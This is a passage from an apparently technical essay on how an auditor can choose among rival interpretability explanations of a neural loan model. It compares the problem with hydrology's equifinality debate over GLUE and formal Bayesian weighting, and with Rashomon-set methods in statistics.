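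Voting does the most harm when the network has alternative pathways. Suppose six of ten runs find a pathway through head 5 and the other four find one through head 9. A threshold of 50% deletes head 9, and a threshold of 70% deletes both. The auditor can check for this by counting the runs that contain both pathways. If the search included each pathway independently, two or three of the ten runs should contain both. If none do, as here, the pathways may be substitutes, and she should keep both circuits and test them by removing the two heads separately and together.

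Agreement with other kinds of evidence is a stronger reason to prefer an explanation, provided that the evidence is independent. Méloux and colleagues recommend a framework by Vilas and colleagues (2024) that follows cognitive neuroscience in explaining a system at several levels and testing each explanation in several ways. For the bank, a postcode circuit gains support if a latent for postcodes recurs at the same place in the network and removing that latent changes the same decisions. It gains much less if the circuit, the latent and a probe all come from the same applicants' data, because the overlap between postcode and length of residence could bias all three.

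An explanation's usefulness is good evidence for it when the explanation predicts the results of new interventions, since a false explanation can get them wrong. Success at steering the model is weaker evidence. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which random baselines matched trained sparse autoencoders on probing and causal editing. If a random baseline can do as well, a successful edit does not show that the trained autoencoder found the network's own features.

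### Stricter causal abstraction

Méloux and colleagues prefer a stricter tie-breaker, based on causal abstraction. This theory, which underlies interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), compares a network's states with those of a simpler algorithm. The full theory requires the algorithm to account for all of the network's states, but the usual tests check only the parts that the explanation mentions. Under the full theory, an auditor who leaves out a component has to show that it makes no difference. The residence circuit would then have to hold when the auditor changes the postcode's activation, which is the test that separated it from the others. This tie-breaker therefore amounts to requiring more tests, and it is the best justified of those considered here.

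There is still a choice of how to match the network's activations to the algorithm's values. An unrestricted non-linear map is far too permissive. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently complex map can recover which input produced an activation, compute what the algorithm would do with that input, and return an activation that produces the required answer. Most of the computation then takes place in the map, so the match provides almost no evidence about the network.

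The choice of map also changes where the algorithm appears to be. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to take two pairs of vectors and detect when the vectors matched in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, IIA for an algorithm that checks each pair separately fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two results were no longer easy to separate there. With a flexible map, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

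They know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth. Testing the map on inputs that differ more from its training data is a useful check. On indirect object identification, flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, but their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low on sentences with names absent from the training data. An auditor should reject a map that fails in this way, however well it scores on familiar names.

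Allowing only linear maps is a reasonable default for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a large pretrained language model, although researchers had found them in small recurrent networks. But this is weak evidence when most researchers look with linear tools. Some neuroscientists also think even linear maps are too permissive. The auditor should list the kind of map she used among the assumptions behind her result.

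### Whether uniqueness matters

Perhaps the auditor should not try to choose. Pragmatists argue that an explanation is adequate if it helps someone predict or control the system, a view Méloux and colleagues trace to philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein. For example, physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics. The two formulations start from different quantities but yield the same predictions, so an engineer can use either without asking which is true.

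Some interpretability researchers have taken this view. In the dispute over dormant pathways, Wu and colleagues defended their method partly by arguing that its explanations let people predict and manipulate the network. Barez and colleagues treat pragmatic interpretability, which aims at practical interventions, as a separate research programme from the ambitious kind, which aims at complete understanding.

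The auditor replies that her verdict may depend on which explanation is true. The residence circuit and the postcode circuits predict the same decisions for nearly all of the bank's current applicants, but the system is lawful if the residence circuit is the true explanation and unlawful if one of the postcode circuits is. The repair would also differ, since deleting length of residence from the application form would not help applicants if the network uses their postcodes.

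A pragmatist can answer that this difference is practical too, because the circuits imply different results when someone changes the postcode. That is right, and it narrows the dispute. The pragmatist and the auditor can agree to ignore differences that no possible test could reveal, as with the two formulations of mechanics. They should also agree that success on ordinary inputs is too narrow a measure of usefulness. The auditor can stop testing once every surviving explanation leads to the same verdict and the same remedy. Both postcode circuits imply that the bank is breaking the law, but an engineer who wants to remove a head still needs to know which head to remove.

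### Training a network to admit fewer explanations

A developer can reduce the number of rival explanations before an audit. Training a network on several tasks at once did this in the logic-gate experiments. Barez and colleagues survey methods that make a network's weights, attention or features sparse during training. However, in the follow-up study of small perceptrons, sparse weights were only weakly related to whether an explanation was unique.

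Madsen and colleagues took a more direct approach with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before training, they fixed a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. They then placed a layer between the main network and the output that splits the model's internal state into concepts. The score $\ell_y$ for each possible output token $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y),$$

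where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is a residual that no concept accounts for. Two auditors who ask how much each concept contributed will get the same answer, because they read it directly from the model's computation instead of fitting a dictionary afterwards.

Madsen and colleagues describe this as constraining the Rashomon set. A second training run would still produce different parameters, but it would use the same library and the same form of sum. The method makes only the last step of the computation unambiguous, and the guarantee does not extend to every neuron or attention head. An ordinary transformer still computes which concepts are active, and several circuits may explain that earlier computation equally well.

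This approach has several drawbacks for the developer. Someone has to build the library, and Madsen and colleagues had to annotate more than a trillion tokens of training text with its concepts. In experiments with smaller models, adding the concept layer shifted the curve of performance against compute by what they describe as a small, fixed offset. The finished base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so the comparison does not show how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

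Part of each output also remains uninterpreted, because removing this residual reduced the model's abilities too much. After instruction training, concepts accounted for 89% of the output scores by the paper's measure, but that figure includes concepts the model learned without labels. There are about three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one, so the share that a person could read by name may be much smaller. Instruction training also increased the overlap between labelled and unlabelled concepts, from 1.55 to 2.86 on a measure where lower is better.

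For an auditor, the most serious problem is concept leakage, where a concept encodes information that isn't in its label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. If a loan model's "repayment history" concept also encoded the postcode, the sum would be exact and both auditors would agree on it, yet they could both clear a bank that was breaking the law. To detect the leak, they would still have to change only the postcode and check whether the "repayment history" concept changed.

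## Weighting the surviving explanations, and the objections to it

When no feasible test separates the remaining explanations, the auditor could weight each one by how well it fits and report a weighted answer. Hydrologists have done this with river models since 1992, when Keith Beven and Andrew Binley introduced Generalised Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation (GLUE). Many modellers adopted it because it is easy to run, but several statisticians argued that its results have no statistical meaning. The dispute is mostly about how much a slightly better fit should count, which an auditor who weights circuits must also decide.

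### How GLUE turns fit into weights

As Vrugt, ter Braak and colleagues (2008), in *Equifinality of formal (DREAM) and informal (GLUE) Bayesian approaches in hydrologic modeling?*, describe it, the method has six steps:

1. Draw many parameter sets at random from a prior distribution, usually a uniform one between a minimum and a maximum for each parameter.
2. Run the model with each set and score its fit to the observations.
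3. Drop every set that scores below a threshold.
4. Divide each remaining score by the sum of the remaining scores, so that the weights add up to 1.
5. Attach each set's weight to its prediction.
6. Sort the predictions from lowest to highest and add up the weights along the way. The prediction at which the running total reaches 5% is the lower bound, and the one at which it reaches 95% is the upper bound.

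The most common score is the inverse error variance,

$$L_i = (\sigma_i^2)^{-T},$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the errors that parameter set $i$ makes and $T$ is an exponent that the user chooses. Suppose three sets survive with error variances of 0.10, 0.11 and 0.125, and they predict that the next flood will peak at 100, 110 and 130 cubic metres per second.

| $T$ | Weights | Weighted average of the peak |
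|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 113 |
| 1 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.30 | 112 |
| 10 | 0.67, 0.26, 0.07 | 105 |
| 500 | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 100 |

With $T = 1$, the bounds are 100 and 130. With $T = 500$, both bounds are 100, as if the other two sets had been rejected. Most users set $T$ to 1 by convention.

In later versions, limits of acceptability replace the threshold in step 3, and the weights depend on where a prediction falls within the limits. Beven suggests a triangular weight, which is highest at the measured value and falls to zero at either limit, or a trapezoidal one with a flat top for values that the measurement cannot distinguish. The modeller then has to combine the weights from all the time steps, and the result depends heavily on the method. If one parameter set has a weight of 0.90 at each of 1,000 time steps and another has 0.89, their averages are almost equal, but multiplying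 the weights makes the first set's total weight about 71,000 times the second's.

### What a formal likelihood does with the same errors

The inverse error variance is an informal likelihood, which means that the modeller chose it by judgement. A formal likelihood comes from a stated probability model of the errors. The simplest such model treats the errors as independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero, so the likelihood of $n$ errors $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is

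$$(2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\sum_t e_t^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the modeller estimates $\sigma^2$ separately for each parameter set, the exponential term is the same for all of them, and the likelihood is proportional to $(\sigma_i^2)^{-n/2}$, which is the GLUE score with $T = n/2$.

With 1,000 observations, $T$ is therefore 500. The second set's likelihood is about 21 orders of magnitude below the first's, although its typical error is only 5% larger. The third set's is about 48 orders below the first's. Beven objects that the theory, because it assumes that the best model is correct, produces such a sharp peak even when parameter sets elsewhere fit nearly as well. In this simple case, the dispute between formal and informal weights is about whether the exponent should grow with the number of observations.

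### Incoherence and slow learning

Mantovan and Todini (2006), in *Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment*, argued that GLUE is incoherent as a form of Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference multiplies each model's prior weight by its likelihood and normalises the results, then repeats the process when more data arrive. The final weights must be the same whether the data are used all at once or in batches.

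The usual GLUE score fails this requirement. Suppose parameter sets P and Q have the following error variances on two equal halves of a record, and their errors average zero in each half:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance, first half | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Error variance, second half | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Error variance, whole record | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Score on the whole record, $T = 1$ | 6.67 | 6.67 |
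| Product of the scores on the halves | 50.0 | 44.4 |

A modeller who scores the whole record at once finds a tie, but one who updates the weights halfway through the same measurements prefers P by 12.5%. A Gaussian likelihood with one fixed error variance gives a tie either way, because it depends only on the sum of the squared errors.

Mantovan and Todini also objected that GLUE extracts too little information from observations. With $T = 1$, the weights depend on the size of the errors but not on their number, so the three parameter sets above would keep weights of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.30 whether there were ten observations or ten thousand.

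A model that predicts the same value $\theta$ every day shows how much this matters. Suppose the measurements scatter around their own average with a variance of 1. The error variance is $1 + d^2$, where $d$ is the gap between $\theta$ and that average. The formal 95% interval for $\theta$ is about ±0.2 after 100 independent measurements and ±0.02 after 10,000. If a GLUE user keeps every value of $\theta$ within 1 of the average and sets $T$ to 1, the interval is ±0.92 in both cases.

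Mantovan and Todini traced the idea of equifinality to this reduced capacity to learn. If they are right, many apparent ties between river models come from a scoring rule that ignores most of the evidence. That criticism has less force for small neural networks, because the 85 perfect circuits in the XOR network tied exactly on every possible input, without any weighting. It does apply to an auditor who calls two circuits tied because their scores differ by one point, without checking how many prompts the scores are based on.

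### Bounds that miss future observations

*Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method* (Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues, 2008) tested GLUE on a linear rainfall-runoff model, for which ordinary regression gives the exact answers. It found that GLUE with an informal likelihood generally fails to capture how precisely the parameters are estimated or how far predictions differ from future observations.

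The constant model illustrates the first failure, since its GLUE interval stays at ±0.92 no matter how precisely the data determine $\theta$. The second failure happens because most GLUE bounds cover only the spread of the models' predictions, not the scatter of the measurements around them. If the bounds run from 100 to 110 and future measurements scatter around 105 with a standard deviation of 20, only about 20% of those measurements will fall inside the bounds.

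Stedinger and colleagues conclude that a likelihood produces "arbitrary results without statistical validity" if it does not reasonably reflect the distribution of the errors. They object to the score rather than the six steps. They report that the same procedure, with a valid likelihood, gives prediction intervals that agree with standard statistical analyses.

### The defence: errors that are not random

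Beven, Smith and Freer replied to Mantovan and Todini twice. In their first reply, *Comment on "Hydrological forecasting uncertainty assessment"* (2007), they argued that the original comparison was unfair because Mantovan and Todini had used artificial data and given the Bayesian method the exact error structure, but had ignored that structure when they applied GLUE. They said that GLUE, given similar knowledge, was just as coherent, because formal Bayesian inference is a special case of it.

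For real data, they proposed scoring blocks of observations and multiplying the blocks' scores. The number of blocks then acts as the exponent. If a parameter set has the same error variance in each of ten blocks, multiplying ten scores with $T = 1$ gives the same result as one score with $T = 10$. This method makes the weights coherent as long as everyone keeps to the same blocks, but choosing ten blocks is in effect a judgement that the record contains about ten separate pieces of evidence.

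In the second answer, *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?*, Beven, Smith and Freer (2008) slightly changed Mantovan and Todini's artificial example by adding errors to the input data and model structure. The formal method then produced well-defined but incorrect parameter distributions.

The constant model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the instrument reads 0.5 too high all year. After 10,000 readings, the formal interval is ±0.02 around a value that is 0.5 too high. The GLUE interval of ±0.92 contains the right value, but only by luck, because the calculation did not detect the fault. If the instrument had read 2 too high, both intervals would have missed it. The example supports the claim that formal precision can be false, but gives no reason to think $T = 1$ produces the right width.

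Correlation between errors also reduces the information in a record. For estimating an average, $n$ errors with a correlation of $\rho$ between neighbours are worth about

$$n\,\frac{1 - \rho}{1 + \rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, 1,000 observations count as about 111. As a rough guide, using that number in the Gaussian formula puts the second parameter set behind the first by a factor of about 200, not by 21 orders of magnitude.

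A formal likelihood can account for correlated errors if the modeller knows the form of the correlation. But errors from a faulty model or rain gauge may not follow any pattern a modeller would think to specify, and the pattern may change from one storm to the next. Beven and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to choose between the methods, because nobody knows how much information real data contain.

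### The two methods on the same rivers

Vrugt and colleagues ran both methods on the Leaf River and the French Broad River in the United States, using a five-parameter model. They fitted it to five years of daily flows on each river and tested it on later years.

For the formal method, they used a likelihood with correlated errors and gave every storm its own multiplier to raise or lower the recorded rainfall. This brought the number of unknowns to 63 on one river and 65 on the other. They explored these with DREAM, a Markov chain Monte Carlo program that samples each region of the parameter space in proportion to its probability. For GLUE, they drew 100,000 random parameter sets, kept the best 1% and set $T$ to 1.

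A 95% interval should contain about 95% of the measured flows. The widths are in cubic metres per second:

| River and period | DREAM: flows inside | GLUE: flows inside | DREAM: width | GLUE: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, fitting | 94.2% | 76.9% | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Leaf, testing | 92.2% | 72.1% | 30.3 | 30.9 |
| French Broad, fitting | 94.8% | 88.4% | 15.9 | 17.1 |
| French Broad, testing | 93.2% | 88.8% | 18.4 | 22.8 |

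Vrugt and colleagues' conclusion that the two methods can give very similar estimates of total uncertainty is generous. The intervals were similar in width, but the GLUE intervals were wider in every row and still contained fewer of the flows. On the Leaf River, more than a quarter of the test flows fell outside GLUE's 95% interval.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the likelihood. The DREAM intervals allowed for errors in the rainfall and for the remaining scatter, while the GLUE intervals showed only the spread of the 1,000 accepted parameter sets. Stedinger and colleagues would therefore have predicted part of the shortfall. GLUE also needed a twentieth as many model runs as DREAM.

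DREAM and GLUE differed much more in their parameters than in their predictions. DREAM confined the parameters to narrow ranges, whereas the parameter sets that GLUE accepted covered almost all of the prior ranges. Vrugt and colleagues ask whether equifinality might result from a weak procedure that attributes all the uncertainty to the parameters. They therefore advise caution in drawing conclusions about equifinality from GLUE.

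Beven had already objected to adjusting the rainfall in this way. River models often predict too little flow when a long dry spell ends. Raising the recorded rainfall corrects the flow but may leave too much water in the model's soil. A lower multiplier for a later storm can then hide the excess, so the multipliers may reflect the model's faults more than errors in the rain gauges. Vrugt and colleagues found average multipliers of 0.99 on one river and 0.93 on the other, which is reassuring about the rainfall record as a whole but not about single storms. The best evidence for their error model is that its intervals contained 92% to 93% of the flows in years they had not used for fitting.

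The test is the useful part of this study for an auditor. Anyone can check a claim of 95% coverage by counting how many new observations fall inside the bounds, whatever philosophy produced the bounds.

### Hard limits as a statement about errors

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), a method from statistics, narrows the gap between the two camps. The researcher draws parameters from the prior, uses them to simulate data, and keeps them if the simulated data lie within a chosen tolerance of the real data. She doesn't need to write down a likelihood. If the tolerance is small enough, the parameters she keeps approximate a sample from the posterior.

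Sadegh and Vrugt (2013), in *Bridging the gap between GLUE and formal statistical approaches*, showed that GLUE with limits of acceptability is a special variant of ABC in which every measured flow has its own tolerance. A parameter set $\theta$ survives only if the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|Q_t - M_t(\theta)| \le \varepsilon_t\,\big]$$

equals 1, where $Q_t$ is the measured flow, $M_t(\theta)$ the predicted flow and $\varepsilon_t$ the limit at time $t$.

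ABC approximates the Bayesian answer when the tolerance is small, but Wilkinson (2008), in *Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) gives exact results under the assumption of model error*, proved that it can be exact even with a larger tolerance if the model has an additive error that is equally likely to take any value within that tolerance. If the researcher compares summaries of the data, the summaries must also preserve all the relevant information. Hard limits then amount to assuming that an error is equally likely to lie anywhere inside them and never lies outside. Every surviving parameter set has the same likelihood under this assumption, so all get equal weight unless their prior probabilities differ. A modeller who uses triangular weights is assuming that small errors are more likely than large ones, and should be able to say why.

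The correspondence is imperfect because ABC assumes a model with a random element, whereas most river models give the same output every time. As the tolerance shrinks, a model without randomness yields at most a single solution instead of a distribution. When the limits are wide compared with the errors, as they usually are in GLUE, adding randomness changes the result very little.

Generalised Bayesian inference deals with the charge of incoherence more directly. As Pesonen (2025) explains in *Surrogate-based ABC matches generalized Bayesian inference under specific discrepancy and kernel choices*, it puts a loss function in place of the log-likelihood so that the results are less sensitive to modelling errors. In its usual form, a model's weight is proportional to

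$$\text{prior} \times \exp(-\eta \times \text{loss}),$$

where $\eta$ sets how strongly the data count. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, parameter sets P and Q tie however the modeller splits the record, because the losses on the two halves simply add up. Coherence therefore does not depend on believing that the errors are Gaussian. The modeller still has to choose $\eta$, and faces the same question about the information in the data as with $T$.

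### Finding the acceptable models more efficiently

A practical weakness of GLUE is that random draws seldom land on acceptable parameter sets. Vrugt later worked with Beven on this problem, and their paper *Embracing Equifinality with Efficiency* (Vrugt and Beven, 2017) adapted DREAM to search within limits of acceptability. The program runs several chains at once. Each chain proposes a new parameter set by adding the difference between other chains' sets to its own, then counts how many observations the new set predicts within the limits. The chain moves to the new set if the count is at least as high as before. Once a chain's set meets every limit, the chain moves only to other sets that also do.

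On an artificial river with two parameters and 25 daily flows, about 33% of the program's proposals were acceptable, compared with 28 of 20,000 random draws (0.14%). The range of acceptable predictions is not a prediction interval, and even with a correct model it missed the measured flow on three of the 25 days.

The second test used a 14-parameter model of the Leaf River and set limits of about ±40% around each measured flow. The best of 100,000 random draws met the limits on 2,401 days, while the adapted program reached about 2,800 days, or 76% of the record. No parameter set met all the limits, so the modeller should reject the model under either search. But the gap of about 400 days shows how easily a modeller could wrongly reject a model because the search missed its best parameter sets.

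A circuit search could use the same rule by adding and removing edges and counting how many of the auditor's limits the new circuit meets. That would help her find acceptable circuits, but how often the program visits each one depends on what its prior makes equally likely.

### Near-certain weights from correlated prompts

A formal likelihood for circuits is easy to write down, which makes it tempting. Suppose a network gives 1,000 yes-or-no answers, and two circuits agree with it on 97% and 96% of them. If the network's answer matches a circuit's with probability $a$, and the prompts are independent, $k$ matches out of $n$ have the likelihood

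$$a^k(1 - a)^{n-k}.$$

If $a$ is set to each circuit's own rate of agreement, the first circuit's weight is 14 orders of magnitude larger. The description lengths in the previous section give equally extreme weights, because each bit saved doubles the weight.

Nobody should believe this number. If the first circuit fails on 30 prompts and the second on 40 different ones, there is still about a one in ten chance that the second would do better on a fresh set of 1,000 prompts of the same kind. The whole network produced the answers, and each circuit fails wherever the parts it omits make a difference, so it will fail on the same prompts again if the auditor repeats the test with the same replacement activations. The likelihood is so lopsided because it is calculated as if one of the circuits, plus random mistakes, had produced the answers. Beven makes this point about river models. It is clearer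 for circuits, because the auditor knows that the errors come from what the explanation leaves out.

Prompts are also rarely independent. If the auditor wrote 50 templates and filled each with 20 names, a circuit may succeed or fail on all 20 prompts from a template together. The evidence is then closer to 50 independent prompts than to 1,000, and the first circuit's lead falls from 14 orders of magnitude to a factor of about 5. The auditor can reasonably allow for this by scoring each template as one block, as Beven and colleagues did with river records.

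### What counts as equally likely beforehand

GLUE users usually draw parameters uniformly, but which values a uniform draw favours depends on how they write the parameter. For a recession time between 1 and 100 days, about 91% of uniform draws exceed 10 days, compared with 50% if the modeller draws its logarithm uniformly. This difference may hardly matter with informative data, but weak weights, such as those with $T = 1$, leave much of it in the final answer.

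The problem is far worse for circuits. If every set of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges were equally likely to be the circuit, the circuit would almost certainly contain between 15,900 and 16,600 edges, because nearly all sets are about that size. A uniform prior over circuits therefore means being almost certain that the mechanism uses about half the network, which no researcher believes.

In practice, what the auditor samples depends on the search settings, so the shares in Mahale's study are unreliable as weights. They are 41.1% for "early layers, distributed" and 28.5% for "late layers, sparse", but leaving the two largest circuit sizes out of the grid would change them to about 9% and 44%, even though the network would be the same.

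Expert opinion is another possible source of weights. Sebok, Henriksen and colleagues (2022), in *Use of expert elicitation to assign weights to climate and hydrological models ...*, asked experts which models were most likely to predict the effects of climate change correctly. The experts judged some hydrological models more likely than others, but rated the climate models equally probable. Researchers have much less experience of which kinds of circuit explanation turn out to be right, so an honest panel would often weight those equally too. Even with equal weights, researchers would still have to decide what to count.

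### Duplicates and overlapping explanations

Equal weights can overcount an explanation when a search returns many versions of it that differ only in idle edges. Suppose a search of the bank's loan network returns one postcode circuit and forty versions of the residence circuit, each with a different idle edge. Equal weights give the residence explanation 98% of the total, but the auditor has found only two distinct explanations, and the extra versions of the residence circuit are no evidence against the postcode explanation.

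Merging duplicates first removes the worst of this problem, but the result depends on how far she merges. The previous section left her with one residence circuit and two postcode circuits, which run through different attention heads. Postcode use gets a weight of two thirds if she counts these as three explanations, but a half if she counts them as two claims about what the network reads. Both ways of counting are valid, because an engineer needs to distinguish the heads and a court may not need to.

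River modellers have a partial answer to this problem. Neighbouring parameter sets that fit well get a large total weight when there are many of them, which is reasonable if the prior expresses how plausible that region of parameter space was. An auditor has no comparable reason to think that an explanation with many idle variants was more plausible to begin with.

Normalising also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive. In the toy network with two copies of the input, the circuit through $A$ and the circuit through $B$ both describe pathways that exist, but a reader who sees weights of 0.5 and 0.5 may conclude that only one is real and the auditor doesn't know which. In the bank's case, the auditor could make the same mistake by reporting a 50% chance that the network uses repayment history and a 50% chance that it uses postcode, when it uses both. Before weighting the explanations,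 the auditor should rewrite each one as a claim about the whole mechanism, so that no two can be true together.

### Claims that have no average

A weighted average of three flood peaks is at least a possible flood peak, but many claims about networks can't be averaged this way. If half the weight is on circuits that locate a behaviour in the early layers and half on circuits that locate it in the late layers, the middle layers are not a good compromise, because none of the circuits locates the behaviour there.

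Even numerical predictions can average to a value that every explanation excludes. For the test that replaces the postcode's activation, equal weights on the residence view (no fall in refusals) and the postcode view (a fall of 30 points) give a forecast of a 15-point fall, a result that would refute all three circuits. The bounds in step 6 of GLUE would run from 0 to 30, which is a little better but still wrongly implies that any value in between is plausible.

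Feature dictionaries are even harder to average. In the earlier example of data spread evenly round a circle, averaging the directions from two runs produces a third orientation that neither run learned. Weighting dictionaries by reconstruction error would not help, because the error is weak evidence of whether a particular latent is real. It makes more sense to average a measured effect, such as the share of decisions that change when the auditor removes the postcode subspace found in each run. Duplicates matter here too, as in the pooled dictionaries that kept copies of latents associated with gender.

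### When weights are defensible

Weights are easiest to justify when several measurements estimate the same quantity and differ only because of the auditor's own random sampling. She might measure the effect of removing one head on three independent random samples of applicants, with standard errors of 1, 1 and 2 points. Weighting each measurement by the inverse of its squared standard error gives weights of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11 and produces the most precise unbiased average. The formal assumptions hold because she drew the samples herself, but they would not hold if the three figures came from different kinds of ablation.

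She can also use rough weights to decide what to test next. If one explanation fits much better than the rest, she may want to spend the first week testing it. Poorly chosen weights would then waste time but not affect the findings, as long as she tests the low-weight explanations before dropping them.

GLUE is meant for forecasting, but an auditor seldom needs forecasts because she can usually run the network on the applicant in question. Weighted forecasts become useful when she no longer can, for example when the developer has withdrawn access and a regulator asks about the effect of a change she did not test.

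In that case, after merging the duplicates, she should forecast a number that can vary continuously between the explanations' predictions. She should also repeat the calculation with different exponents and a different prior over circuits. If the weighted forecast moves as much as the flood peak did between $T = 1$ and $T = 10$, she should report how far it moved.

Above all, she should check the bounds against interventions she measured but did not use in setting the weights. If 90% bounds are accurate, they will contain 14 or fewer of 20 independent results only about 1% of the time, so a count that low is strong evidence that the bounds are too narrow. Passing the check supports forecasts for similar interventions, but it gives much less support to forecasts for a change unlike any she tested.

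The record should also include the choices behind the weights. *The CREDIBLE Uncertainty Estimation (CURE) toolbox* (Page, Smith and colleagues, 2023) presents hydrology software that requires users to define every assumption behind an analysis and automatically logs them. For a set of circuits, the log would include the search settings, the prior, the rule for merging duplicates, the exponent and the blocks of prompts.

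Even so, the auditor should not treat the weights as probabilities, because they depend on how she counted the circuits and on which ones her search happened to find. If the postcode circuits hold two thirds of the weight, that does not mean there is a two-thirds chance that the bank's network uses postcodes. To report on whether it does, she should set the weights aside and state what each surviving circuit implies, including the range of effects the circuits predict.

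## Stating what holds across the whole acceptable set

An auditor who has set the weights aside can still ask what the remaining explanations have in common and how much they differ. Statisticians have developed methods for studying this in prediction models, where the set of remaining models is called a Rashomon set.

### How large the set is

The definition given earlier compares every model with a reference model fixed in advance, whereas *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) compares each model with the best one on the available data. The paper also defines the Rashomon ratio as the volume of the Rashomon set divided by the volume of the whole class. If the class is finite and every model in it counts equally, the ratio is the share of models that are in the set. In the XOR network, 85 of 262,144 possible circuits had zero error, so the ratio at a margin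 of zero is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,000.

There can be many good models even when the ratio is low. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) calculated the ratio on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex, for example as decision trees grew from one level to seven. The number of good models can rise while the ratio falls, because the total number of models grows much faster. With $2^{32{,}491}$ possible circuits in GPT-2 small, even a minute ratio could leave more acceptable circuits than anyone could list. The ratio is therefore more useful for judging how hard a random search will be than for describing the acceptable models.

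### Choosing the margin

Researchers mostly choose the margin by convention. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a drop in accuracy of 1% to 3% as typical. *Rashomon in the Streets* used 5% for models that predict a car's next action from a driving scene. At that margin, all 100 of its boosted-tree models qualified, because their scores were within 2% of each other, but only 32 of its 116 graph neural networks did.

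One way to choose the margin is to raise it gradually and look for a plateau, where the set stops growing. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, trained 85 models of six kinds to predict Californian house prices. The set reached 16 models at a margin of about 10% and then stopped growing, so they chose 15%. A margin on the plateau is a sensible choice because small changes to it don't alter the set. But the plateau depends on which models they trained, and with more candidates the set might have kept growing.

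With a margin measured from the best model, at least one model always passes, which was also the weakness of the old 30% rule in hydrology. An auditor should instead use her limits of acceptability, which can leave the set empty. Loosening those limits can only add members, so a range may widen but can't narrow. Some claims may stop holding for every member, and no new ones can start to.

### The least and greatest reliance on a variable

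To measure how much a model relies on a variable, Fisher and colleagues scramble that variable across the data and calculate

$$MR(f) = \frac{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ with the variable scrambled}}{\text{expected loss of } f \text{ on ordinary data}}.$$

A value of 1 means the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. Model class reliance (MCR) is the range from the lowest to the highest value in the Rashomon set. If the top of the range is low, no good model relies much on the variable, and if the bottom is high, every good model relies on it heavily.

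Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a commercial score used in US courts to predict reoffending. Its formula is secret, so they fitted flexible models to the scores of 3,373 defendants in Florida and kept those whose loss was within about 10% of a reference model's.

| Variables | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
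| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Every good model relied more on age and criminal history than any good model relied on race and sex. The reference model alone could not have shown this. The comparison is less certain than the ranges suggest, because the 95% intervals overlap slightly. It also assumes that at least one good model relies on these variables, or on unmeasured stand-ins for them, as much as COMPAS does.

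Finding the ends of the range is an optimisation problem. Let $a$ be a model's ordinary loss and $b$ its loss with the variable scrambled. Suppose the researcher can find the minimum $h$ of $\gamma a + b$ over the entire class, for some number $\gamma$, and that $h$ is not negative. Every model with an ordinary loss of at most $\epsilon_{\text{abs}}$ then satisfies

$$\frac{b}{a} \ge \frac{h}{a} - \gamma \ge \frac{h}{\epsilon_{\text{abs}}} - \gamma.$$

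With $\gamma = 1$, $h = 0.5$ and a loss limit of 0.2, no acceptable model has a reliance below 1.5. Fisher and colleagues search for the $\gamma$ that gives the tightest bound, and use a similar argument for the upper bound. The guarantee depends on finding the true minimum, which is feasible for linear and kernel models but remained an open problem for neural networks.

### Listing the members or sampling them

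*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists the whole acceptable set for small decision trees. On every dataset tested, it found many more distinct members than four sampling methods, which often returned duplicates or trees outside the margin. The method in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) lists the trees from best to worst, so a user who stops it early still has the complete set for a smaller margin.

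Nobody can list every good neural network, so researchers train many and keep the good ones. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) fine-tuned many models from the same starting point with different random seeds, and kept 100 whose error was within 0.03 of the best. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* calls such a collection an empirical Rashomon set, because it contains only models that the training procedure reached.

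### Importance that survives resampling

Even a complete list can depend heavily on the sample of data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, resampled one dataset of 124 observations 500 times and listed the good trees for each resample. The sets ranged from ten trees to more than ten thousand. On a scale where 0 means no importance, one variable's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample and from 0.33 to 0.36 in another. A researcher would conclude that the variable is dispensable from the first resample and essential from the second.

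Their remedy is to average over $B$ resamples. For each one they calculate the share of good models in which variable $j$ has an importance of at most $k$:

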